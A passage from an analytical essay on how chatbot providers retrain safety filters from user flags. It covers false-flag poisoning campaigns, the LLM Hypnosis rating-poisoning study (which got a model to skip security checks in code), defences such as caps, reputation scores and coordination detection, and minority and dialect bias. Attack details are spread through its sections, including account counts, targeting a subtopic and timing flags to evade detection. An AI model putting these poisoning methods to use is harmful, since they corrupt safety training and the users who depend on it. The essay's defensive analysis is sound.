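Suppose a chatbot writes 2,000 responses a week on a harmless topic, and its provider uses flags directly as labels. Sixty accounts ask about the topic, get ten harmless responses each, and flag them all. The training set now has 2,600 responses on the topic, with 600 of them (23%) labeled harmful.

If the provider counts one flag per account and discards the other flagged responses, only 60 of 2,060 responses, or 3%, have the wrong label. But if the attackers use 600 accounts that each file one flag, the share rises back to 23%.

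A filter that learned these proportions accurately would give a typical response on the topic a score of about 0.23. An operator who blocks anything above 0.5 would see little change, but one who sets the threshold at 0.2 for a dangerous category could block the whole topic.

False reports can have more effect if engineers keep every response labeled "harmful", because these are rare, but only a sample of the rest. Attackers can also concentrate on a subtopic, where there are fewer ordinary responses to outweigh theirs. The table shows the share of responses with a false "harmful" label in each case.

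| Ordinary responses in the training set | 60 accounts, ten flags each, no cap | 60 accounts, one flag counted each | 600 accounts, one flag each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 2,000 on the topic | 23% | 3% | 23% |
| One in ten, so 200 | 75% | 23% | 75% |
| 300 on the subtopic that the attackers chose | 67% | 17% | 67% |

Engineers can correct for the sampling by giving each harmless response they kept ten times the weight, which makes the figures in the second row match those in the first. They can correct for the attackers' choice of subtopic only if they know about it.

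Human review would remove most of these labels. The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless responses, so about 30 of 600 false flags would become false labels. Real attackers would probably get more through by flagging borderline responses. They would also take up reviewers' time, which may be enough if they want to delay other people's reports.

### Poisoning a language model with ratings

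Attackers can also try to influence the generator by rating its responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are not harm reports but enter training in a similar way. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the responses, like any user, but could not write the responses or change the training process. The attacker upvoted false or unsafe responses and downvoted sound ones. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, trained a model on the mixture, then questioned it without the attacker's prompts. They report results mainly for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

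One experiment used false but plausible financial news. Without any poisoned ratings, the model chose the false claim over the true one in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it did so in 73%. An attacker could produce 100 such ratings with ten accounts.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and doesn't counteract them. If so, a provider cannot rely on its millions of honest users to offset an attack on a subject that few of them ask about.

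The model was much harder to mislead when it had to answer in its own words. In tests with up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, it mostly gave its original answers about the news and an invented animal. When the researchers then poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false claim.

Computer code was an exception. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model already knowing both the safe and the unsafe way to write the code, so the ratings only had to change its preference. This result is probably the more relevant one for safety training, which often teaches a model to avoid harmful responses it is able to write. False "not harmful" votes could make it prefer those responses again.

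General ability hardly changed in these experiments, so a provider that checked only standard benchmarks would have missed the attack. But the results may not carry over to commercial systems. The models were small and old by current standards, and the researchers applied none of the caps or reviews that a provider might use. They did not train GPT-5, a much stronger model, and used it only to check that their prompts could draw out the false statements. Most of the experiments also used a single training method, KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These effects look considerably weaker than those with KTO, though the paper calls them comparable.

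### Caps and what they cost

A cap on flags per account is simple to apply and stops the easiest attacks. Bursztein recommends ensuring that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies a large part of the training data. A provider can limit the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional example less weight. If a user's second flag counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much, and so on, ten flags count as 2.9. The 600 flags from 60 accounts would then count as about 176, or 8% of the topic's data.

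These limits also reduce the influence of the most useful reporters. If a teacher finds ten dangerous answers in an AI chemistry tutor, those reports should count for more than one flag. The provider can avoid this problem by capping only the flags that no reviewer has confirmed.

Attackers get around caps by using more accounts. Bursztein notes that the spread of rate limits, which restrict how often an account can do something, helped create black markets for accounts and internet addresses. An attack with 600 accounts would use only about 0.1% of the accounts Meta found in Pakistan. A provider can make attacks more expensive by counting only flags from accounts that have a payment history or months of normal use. A minimum account age alone won't help much against accounts someone has stored until they are old enough.

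A cap on each topic's unconfirmed flags works however many accounts the attackers have. If the provider limited these flags to 2% of the training data on a topic, for example, it would accept about 41 alongside 2,000 ordinary responses. But if it picked those 41 at random from 600 false flags and 20 correct ones, it would keep only one or two correct ones. The attackers would fail to get the topic blocked, but they would keep nearly all the correct flags out of the training data. A provider that uses such a cap should have people review at least a sample of the flags it leaves out.

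### Reporter reputation

A provider can give more weight to flags from users whose earlier flags were upheld by reviewers. A simple estimate of a user's reliability is (*u* + 1) / (*u* + *r* + 2), where *u* is the number of flags upheld and *r* the number rejected. A new user starts at 50%, and a user with 50 flags upheld and none rejected scores 98%.

An attacker could build up that score with accurate flags and then misuse it. After ten false flags, all rejected, the user with 50 upheld flags would still score 82%, above the 67% of an honest newcomer with one upheld flag. The provider can respond by giving recent verdicts more weight and by keeping separate scores for each subject, so that correct flags about spam don't raise a user's score on medical advice.

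Reputation is easier to fake on a chatbot than on a social platform, where users have to find posts that break the rules. A chatbot user can keep prompting the model until it writes something harmful, then flag it and get credit for a correct report. Reviewers would need to give less credit for harmful responses that users worked hard to get, even though such responses can reveal real weaknesses. Attackers can also take over accounts that already have a good record, as the webmail spammers could.

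Reputation scores also depend on the reviewers' judgment. If reviewers repeatedly fail to recognise a certain kind of harm, later flags from the users who report it will count for less. The scores should still change only after a reviewer has looked at a flag, because lowering a user's score whenever the filter disagreed would give the least weight to the people who had found the filter's mistakes.

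### Finding accounts that act together

Clustering accounts by the messages they vote on can reveal coordination that is invisible in any single account. If two people each vote on 20 messages chosen at random from a million, they will have 0.0004 messages in common on average. A pair with ten in common are almost certainly connected somehow, and a thousand accounts with the same overlap are worth investigating. The connection may be innocent. For example, members of a mailing list receive the same messages.

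In private chatbot conversations, no two users flag the same response, so to detect coordination the provider has to compare the subjects of their prompts, the wording and timing of their complaints, and technical details such as devices and internet addresses. Wording is becoming less useful. Meta's 2026 report describes fake accounts that used AI to mass-produce comments suited to each post, and the same method could write hundreds of different complaints. Meta still found the influence networks in that report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which it considers hard to hide completely.

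If each account files only one flag, there is little behaviour to compare, but the topic may still receive an unusual number of flags. In the previous section's example, users flagged 0.05% of harmless responses. At that rate, a harmless topic with 2,000 responses a week would receive about one flag. Six hundred flags in one week would be an obvious surge, even if each came from a different account. Attackers could spread them over a year, but the topic would still receive about 12 flags a week, far more than normal.

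A surge in flags can also come from sincere users. An update may have broken the chatbot's answers on the topic, or a newspaper may have reported a dangerous answer. Teachers or patients may discuss a bad answer and then all flag it, and people who share a bias can produce the same pattern. Coordination is therefore a reason to review the flags before using them, but it doesn't prove they are false. Reviewers could check a random 50 of the 600 flags. If they found only two or three harmful responses, about as many as they would mistakenly find among 50 harmless ones, the provider could leave all 600 out of training.

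Nimmo and colleagues describe a similarly cautious approach at Meta, where investigators first study a new kind of abuse and take down networks by hand, limiting each action to avoid silencing innocent users. The company later automates detection of the tactics they found. The Indonesian network had already tried to evade detection by replacing letters with numbers in posts about its targets, so the rules need regular updates.

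### Waiting before training

A provider can hold flags for several weeks before training on them. This gives investigators time to find compromised accounts and discard their flags. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to learn which tactics work, because they can't easily connect a change in the filter to something they did a month earlier. Bursztein recommends giving people who probe a classifier as little information as possible, as late as possible.

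Users are more likely to keep reporting if they learn what happened to their flags. The provider can tell them whether a reviewer agreed without saying whether or when the flag entered a training set. It also needs a faster way than retraining to deal with serious harm. If a user reports that the chatbot is recommending a fatal dose of a medicine, staff can confirm the problem and add a temporary block that day, then retrain later.

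Patient attackers can outlast the delay. Meta reports that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, stopped in late January 2026 and returned more than a month later with the same tactics. A group that files false flags for long enough will eventually get some past any waiting period, and may shift the level at which repeated retraining settles. The provider should therefore record which flags went into each version of the filter, so that engineers can remove a group's flags and retrain if investigators later expose it.

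### Measuring what a batch of flags changes

Another way to find harmful training data is to measure its effect. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each suspect message, then counted how many legitimate messages each filter classified correctly. They rejected messages that lowered this count too much. This method caught every message from their broad attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

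The defence failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker tried to block one future message to the victim by guessing some of its words and sending spam that contained them. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages. The defence missed the attack because it barely affected the messages in the test. False reports about one topic are similarly focused, and could also leave a filter's overall accuracy almost unchanged.

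The provider can look for damage from false reports in the topics that users flagged. Bursztein suggests running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and comparing their decisions. If the old classifier blocked 0.1% of responses on a topic and the new one blocks 30%, staff should examine the flags on that topic before releasing the new classifier. A fixed test set can catch the same problem if it includes the topic.

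### Certified limits on the damage

Tests can only show how a system responds to the attacks someone tried. A *certified bound* is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

Suppose a provider keeps a running estimate *θ* of the share of responses on a topic that are harmful. Each new report *z* is 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and changes the estimate to (1 − *η*)*θ* + *ηz* for some small *η*. If honest reports average *μ* and a share *ε* of reports comes from attackers, the estimate's long-run average is (1 − *ε*)*μ* + *εa*, where *a* is the average of the attackers' reports. The attackers therefore shift it by *ε*(*a* − *μ*), which is at most *ε* in size. If they file 3% of the reports, they can move the long-run average by at most three percentage points, even if they watch the estimate and time every report perfectly.

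Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend this kind of guarantee to systems that learn continuously. Earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. Bose and colleagues allow the attacker to see the model after every update and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. For a model with parameters *θ*, let *L*(*θ*) be the damage and *θ′* the parameters after the next update. Then, for any function *λ*, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

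*L*(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ′*)] − *λ*(*θ*),

where E stands for the expected value. Once the process has settled into a steady pattern, *θ* and *θ′* have the same distribution, so the two *λ* terms cancel on average. The average of the whole expression is then just the average damage, which can't be greater than the expression's maximum. Any *λ* gives a valid bound, but a badly chosen one gives a bound too high to be useful.

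The researchers calculated such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of each example. They then used them to choose training settings that limited the damage without losing too much accuracy. On image datasets with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, their simulated attacks always did less damage than the calculated maximum. They also tried the method on a simple reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness. They left deep learning, which includes the training of large language models, to future work.

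Even a certificate for a large model would depend on an assumed share of poisoned data, and a provider doesn't know the true share. The certificate might also limit only the average error across all traffic. If the chatbot writes seven million responses a week, the attackers' 600 flags concern less than 0.01% of them, so that guarantee could hold while 23% of the labels on one topic were false.

### Rewarding honest reports

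Economists call a procedure *incentive-compatible* if participants do best by answering truthfully. An incentive-compatible flagging system would combine users' judgments so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

Suppose the provider asks people to rate the severity of a response from 0 to 10. If 100 honest raters choose 2 and ten attackers choose 10, the average rises to 2.7, but the median, the middle rating, remains 2. The median also removes a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the right answer is 4 can pull the average towards 4 by answering 10, but gains nothing by doing this with the median. However, someone who wants the response blocked whether or not it is harmful will still answer 10, and attackers who control more than half of the ratings control the median.

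Other schemes reward people whose reports match, or help to predict, those of other raters. These schemes can encourage careful answers when raters work independently. But a coordinated group can defeat the schemes by agreeing on its answers in advance, and might earn higher rewards than honest people who sometimes disagree.

Both methods need several judgments on the same output, but normally only one person sees a private chatbot response. With suitable permission and privacy protection, a provider could send some flagged responses to randomly chosen raters, so attackers could not choose which responses they judge. If attackers made up 3% of the raters, they would be the majority on only about 0.3% of random three-person panels. The provider would still have to prevent them from joining the pool in large numbers, so paid or verified raters would be safer than volunteers.

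### The European Union's rules on misuse

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, contains rules for both reliable and abusive reporters. Article 22 requires online platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, the regulator-approved organisations in the Facebook figures given earlier. To qualify, an organisation must have expertise in detecting illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. If a platform finds that a trusted flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must inform the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the flagger's trusted status.

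This is a form of reputation that attackers can't easily build with fake accounts, because an outside body checks each organisation. But it covers very few reports, as the Facebook figures show.

Under Article 23, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then suspend the processing of their notices for a reasonable period. The same applies to complaints against the platform's decisions. Before suspending anyone, the platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of everything the person submitted, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intentions. Considering the share protects active reporters, since ten unfounded notices out of a thousand are more likely to be ordinary mistakes than ten out of ten.

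The rule has the same weakness as a cap on each account. Sixty people who each file ten baseless notices might qualify for suspension, but 600 who each file one would not, because the rule covers only people who file such notices frequently. "Manifestly" also sets a high standard. According to the Act's introductory text, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it was unfounded without any real analysis. False reports about borderline content would usually not meet that standard.

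The two articles apply to platforms that distribute users' content to the public, so they probably do not cover flags on private chatbot conversations. Trusted flaggers also report only illegal content, a narrower category than harmful content. A chatbot provider that adopted similar rules would have to decide for itself how to treat a suspended person's earlier reports in training data, because the articles do not address this. It could start by sending those reports back to reviewers before the next retraining.

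## Keeping minority views from being trained away

Users who report in good faith can distort a filter as badly as an organised campaign can. A filter retrained on their reports can learn to block harmless speech because many people find a minority's way of speaking offensive and flag it. It can also learn to allow a kind of harm that only the minority recognises, because no one else reports it.

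Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a service's users, and all users see the same content equally often. Content A, such as a coded insult, harms members of the minority in a way other users rarely notice. Content B is harmless speech in the minority's idiom, which some other users mistake for aggression. The table shows the share of viewers who flag each.

| Content | Minority (5% of users) | Other users (95%) | All users |
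|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: harms the minority | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| B: harmless speech in the minority's idiom | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9% |

For A, the insult, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. No single threshold blocks A and allows B, the harmless speech. If the provider blocks everything that more than 1% of viewers flag, it blocks both. At 1.7%, it allows A and blocks B, and at 2%, it allows both.

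The provider can block A and allow B by counting flags from the minority and from other users separately, then blocking whatever more than 5% of either group flags.

Sending the flags to reviewers may not help. If only members of the minority recognise A as harmful, and the provider picks three reviewers at random from its users, minority members will outnumber the others on only about 0.7% of panels.

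The example depends on who sees each kind of content. In private chatbot conversations, people who write in the minority's idiom probably see more of B than others do. If the minority made up half of the viewers of both kinds, the overall flag rate would be about 10% for A and 1% for B, and a single threshold would separate the two. But a filter that learned from public posts or hired reviewers' labels could still apply the majority's reaction to private conversations.

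### Dialect bias

The best-known evidence that filters penalise a minority's speech concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others that found racial bias in both the labelling and the automatic detection of toxic language. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive".

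Mire and colleagues looked for a similar bias in reward models, whose scores can be used to train a generator. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and used rule-based software to translate them from standard American English into the dialect. All 17 reward models they tested picked the better response less often after translation, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in standard English, but scored a response that gave out a PIN higher when the prompt was in the dialect. A generator trained on such scores could become less safe for people who speak the dialect.

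It is less clear that reward models penalize the dialect itself. All 17 scored standard English higher than machine translations into the dialect. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translations may have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six language models tested were more likely to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The paper argues that artificial dialect text makes the bias look smaller than it is. These results are evidence about what models tend to write, not about how often a filter blocks dialect speakers.

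A small number of mistaken flags could mislead a filter that has few harmless examples of a dialect to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The paper also cites research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling the dialect, and training-data filters removed much of it.

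Filters can also flag text just because it mentions a group. Early versions of OpenAI's 2022 filter confidently scored the words "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues reduced this bias with 69,000 synthetic examples, built from templates that called something selfish or foolish. They labeled an example hateful if its subject was an ethnic group and safe if its subject was an object, such as a "black blanket". The filter had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult was enough on its own to make text hateful. The average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

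Earlier studies cited by Shim and Jhaver found that social platforms moderate people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, disabled people, plus-sized people and sex workers more often and more severely than other users. It is unclear from this difference alone whether flags, filters or reviewers cause it. Flags could contribute, because some users file them to express a social or political objection.

### When raters disagree about harm

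A minority can be outvoted on harm only if its members judge harm differently from other people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied such differences in *DICES Dataset* by asking 123 people in the United States to rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They recruited raters from several ethnic and age groups and excluded 19 whose work looked careless, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Most labelling projects collect three to five.

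Groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Some groups were also small, such as the multiracial group, which had only 13 raters.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to AI-generated images. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, each defined by age group, gender and ethnicity. Each of the 1,000 images, shown with its prompt, received ratings from at least 20 of those groups. The probability that a Black rater's harm score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women compared with men, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

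These gaps are far smaller than those in the invented example. They may be smaller still for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. But averages can hide large differences over particular images. The gap between Black and White raters narrowed to 0.53 when Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find an image. A provider that asks reviewers only whether "people" would find something harmful may therefore miss some of the disagreement.

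Broad categories can also hide differences within a group. Black raters as a whole agreed with one another 1.12 times as much as with raters outside their group, but for the youngest Black raters the ratio was about 1.4.

A provider may need to consult a group about more than the content that depicts it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women's harm scores differed from men's by nearly the same amount after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related images. Non-White raters' scores also remained distinctive with 200 images related to race or nationality removed.

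*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among raters: some misunderstand the task, some read ambiguous rules differently, and some hold different views of harm. Better rater training can fix misunderstandings, and clearer wording can fix ambiguous rules. If raters' values differ, the provider has to decide how to represent them. A majority vote treats all three cases alike and may discard minority views.

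To find the cause, Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each rater. Software marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, and the model learns which of them lead that rater to answer "unsafe". In tests where language models acted as the raters, these simple models predicted over 80% of the answers correctly. If the models for one group's members repeatedly give weight to a concept that other raters ignore, the group may be noticing a harm that the others miss.

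### Counting each group separately

To use separate thresholds, a provider has to record the group of each person who flags something, and estimate how many people in each group saw the content without flagging it. It also has to update its estimate of how often each group flags content after each release, because groups may adapt to a new filter at different speeds.

The main practical difficulty is that few members of the minority may see a given output. If 2,000 people see content A, about 100 of them belong to the minority and about 20 of those flag it, a rate clearly above the 5% threshold. If only 100 people see it, the provider can expect five minority viewers and one flag, so it would need to group similar outputs or ask more members of the minority for their judgment. A recruited panel with equal numbers from each group, like the one for the image study, avoids much of this problem.

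Giving every group its own threshold also creates more false alarms. If each of 30 groups has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by accident, about a quarter of harmless items will cross at least one. Attackers who pose as members of a small group also need few accounts. Among 100 minority viewers, six false flags would exceed a 5% threshold. Letting a group's flags trigger a review is therefore safer than letting them block content automatically.

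### Predicting what a jury would decide

A provider can't ask people from every group about every output, but it can train a model to predict their answers. Oesterling and colleagues mention *jury learning*, a method by Gordon and others that models individual annotators, with particular emphasis on whose views count in the final prediction.

In a simple version, each label in the training data stays linked to the person who gave it, and a model learns to predict how each person would judge a new text. The operator chooses the make-up of a jury, such as half from the minority and half from other users. The system then draws matching people from the data and adds up their predicted votes.

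Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the minority and 10% of other users would call content A harmful. For content B, it predicts 5% of the minority and 40% of other users. The table shows the expected number of "harmful" votes from a jury of 12.

| Jury | Votes against A | Votes against B |
|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to the population | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Half from the minority | 5.4 | 2.7 |

If four votes are enough to block something, the proportional jury will usually allow A and block B, while the evenly split jury will usually block A and allow B. If blocking takes seven votes, both juries will usually allow A and B. The outcome depends largely on the jury and threshold the operator chooses, though an explicit jury at least lets other people see and dispute those choices.

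The predicted votes may also be wrong. If the training data contains few labels from the minority, the model may assign its members the majority's views or stereotyped ones. Asking a language model to play a member of the group doesn't avoid this problem. Rastogi and colleagues note that such methods cannot fully reproduce people's experience of harm. The provider should keep some real verdicts from each group out of the training data and check that group's predictions against them, because good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of users.

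### Bridging between people who usually disagree

*Bridging* gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which an item's score is the lowest rate of agreement in any group. If agreement means flagging an item as harmful, A scores 0.5% and B scores 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.3% would block A and allow B.

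This works only because a few other users recognise the harm in A. If other users flagged A at 0.05%, the rate for harmless responses in an earlier example, A would score lower than B, and any threshold that blocked A would also block B.

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on the social platform X. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The *Birdwatch* (2022) paper, titled after the program's original name, introduced the algorithm that decides which notes to publish. The algorithm infers users' viewpoints from their past ratings, so nobody has to sort them into groups. A provider could apply the same mathematics to "harmful" and "not harmful" votes.

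A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single axis of opinion, so their product is positive if the user and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm fits all these values by minimising the squared prediction errors, with a penalty for large values. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several other checks.

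For example, suppose users belong to two camps, with *f*ᵤ at 0.5 and −0.5, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for everyone. Leaving out the penalties, a note that everyone rates as helpful gets *i*ₙ = 0.7 and *f*ₙ = 0, so it can be published. If one camp rates the note 1 and the other rates it 0, the values have to satisfy

0.3 + *i*ₙ + 0.5*f*ₙ = 1 and 0.3 + *i*ₙ − 0.5*f*ₙ = 0.

The solution is *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 1, so X does not publish the note. The result is the same whether the favourable camp has 50 members or 50,000. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for the support of a narrow coalition, however large.

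Applied to harm votes, the same rule would stop the majority from getting B blocked over the minority's objections. It would also stop the minority from getting A blocked when nobody else saw the harm.

#### When the axis misses the minority

Even the protection for B depends on an axis that separates the minority from everyone else. X uses only one axis, which mostly corresponds to the political left and right. If the minority's members are spread across it, the algorithm cannot identify them as a group. When left and right both dislike B, the algorithm counts their shared prejudice as agreement across a divide.

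*Bridging Systems* (2023) raised this possibility. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned that it could happen on Meta's platforms, where a similar program operates in the United States. South Asian organisations had given the Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, some evidence that majorities dominated X's notes in India. The Board considered the risk plausible but could not tell how common the problem was. Experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents an algorithm from using several axes. Meta's reply, *Community Notes PAO*, promised to share updates on the company's criteria for expansion but did not mention adding axes.

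In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X's data supports a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding this axis reduced the prediction error by 6% on ratings not used to fit the model, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the most divisive.

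Adding a second axis would not be enough to get those notes published, because their helpfulness scores stayed low when the researchers added it. X would also have to change its publication rule. It could require agreement across both divides, which would make publication harder, or accept agreement across either one, which would make it easier. A provider that wanted to protect a minority would face the same choice for every divide it added.

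#### Too few ratings

Bridging also needs many ratings, which small groups may be unable to supply. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the overall median. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters explained the gap. Among the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment.

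The penalty on large values is one reason a good note can stall. Laprevotte (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to each note. If a note has *k* real ratings that average *r* after correction for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, its score is about *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9). A note with an average of 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

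Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only this test among the core requirements. A third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day. X publishes about 9% of all notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 75.4% of the notes X did, plus 35,945 others. It would have published the shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But a filter that must decide before a user sees a response cannot wait for votes, so bridging is more useful for choosing training labels in borderline cases than for stopping urgent harm.

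#### Pressure to agree and manipulation

In September 2022, X began to require new contributors to build up a record of agreeing with the final verdict on notes before they could write their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the minority, meaning people with less common opinions rather than an ethnic or religious group, fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk took over the company that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause. But raters who had been active before the change shifted more than those who joined later, which suggests that the rule had some effect.

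The reporter reputation scores in the previous section carry the same risk, since they reward users for agreeing with reviewers. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest rewarding consistency instead. Their method predicts each person's ratings from that person's generosity and viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. This preserves the influence of people who reliably disagree with the majority, but also of people who are reliably prejudiced.

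Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings. Even with honest raters, it typically left around 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished. A coordinated group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress nearly all helpful notes with a particular slant, without affecting other notes. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's own assumptions, so these percentages may not hold for real raters.

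The algorithm ignores raters who match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This defence removes some manipulators, but it could also remove sincere members of a minority who often disagree with the verdict.

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement across viewpoints. X now compares a note's score with a second score based only on ratings that X requested. Even honest agreement can be short-lived; according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), many published notes later disappear as agreement falls among raters who do not share the note's viewpoint.

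### What a filter should represent

These methods rest on different ideas of whose judgment a filter should apply. One is that the filter should follow the provider's written policy, no matter who complains. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions forced annotators to fall back on their own judgment, which produced inconsistent labels that the filter had trouble learning from. A clear rule against coded insults could also protect the minority from content A even if nobody else found it offensive. But someone has to write the rule, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing whose values take precedence.

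Rastogi and colleagues argue that AI systems should be able to reflect diverse, often conflicting values. On this view, a filter should represent all the people it affects, including those a majority would outvote. Supporters of bridging look for judgments that people with opposing views can agree on, which makes it harder for one side to use the filter against the other.

The case for separate group verdicts is weakest when a group is wrong. People who oppose vaccination might flag accurate medical advice 20% of the time, while others flag it 0.5% of the time. That advice would look the same as content A in the opening table. Separate counts can show that a group objects, but reviewers still have to decide whether the content is harmful.

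The data needed to count users by group is also sensitive. A record of users' ethnicity, religion or sexuality could expose them if it leaked or a government demanded it. Inferring these traits from conversations would be worse, since users might not know about it. Community Notes doesn't ask for demographic details, but its viewpoint scores can still reveal people's politics. Recruiting a panel is safer because the provider needs personal details from only a few hundred people, who have agreed to give them. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, raters signed a consent form and answered questions about themselves, with the option to choose "Prefer not to answer" for any of them.

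A provider can use different rules for the two harms in the example. It can start a review whenever any group flags something unusually often, so that A gets attention even if most users see nothing wrong with it. Before it labels B as harmful and trains the filter to block similar speech, it can ask people who speak that way what the words mean.

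## Checking what the filter has hidden from its own training data

Suppose the provider whose chatbot recommended ten days without food retrains its filter, and the new version blocks almost every response about fasting. People who ask how to fast safely during Ramadan or before a blood test get a standard refusal. They never see the blocked response, so they can't flag it as harmful or confirm that it was fine. When engineers collect the next training set, the only labeled responses about fasting are the old harmful ones. A filter trained on that set will probably block the subject too, without anyone having checked whether the blocked responses were harmful.

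*Missing labels* are the verdicts nobody could give because the filter blocked the output first. Complaints about wrong blocks supply some of these labels. But users who complain have not read the blocked response, and someone who wanted a dangerous answer can complain too. Many other users will rephrase the question or give up instead of complaining.

Engineers could leave blocked responses out of the training data, but then the filter learns nothing new about fasting. Or they could label them all "harmful" because the filter blocked them, but then the filter is trained on its own guesses. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated a limit on how much a bias can grow when a model's own labels enter its training data. If each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, the total growth is at most (*m* + *k*)/*m* times the bias that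 a single round of training can add. That limit is twice the single-round bias when *m* and *k* are equal, and 100 times when the model labels 99 examples for every one labelled by a person. The proof assumes that people label a representative sample of cases, which reviewers cannot do if they see only what the filter passed.

### Algorithmic censoring

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, define the problem formally. Their main example is a lender that learns whether applicants would repay only if it approves their loans. For a filter, passing a response corresponds to approving a loan. Each round has three steps:

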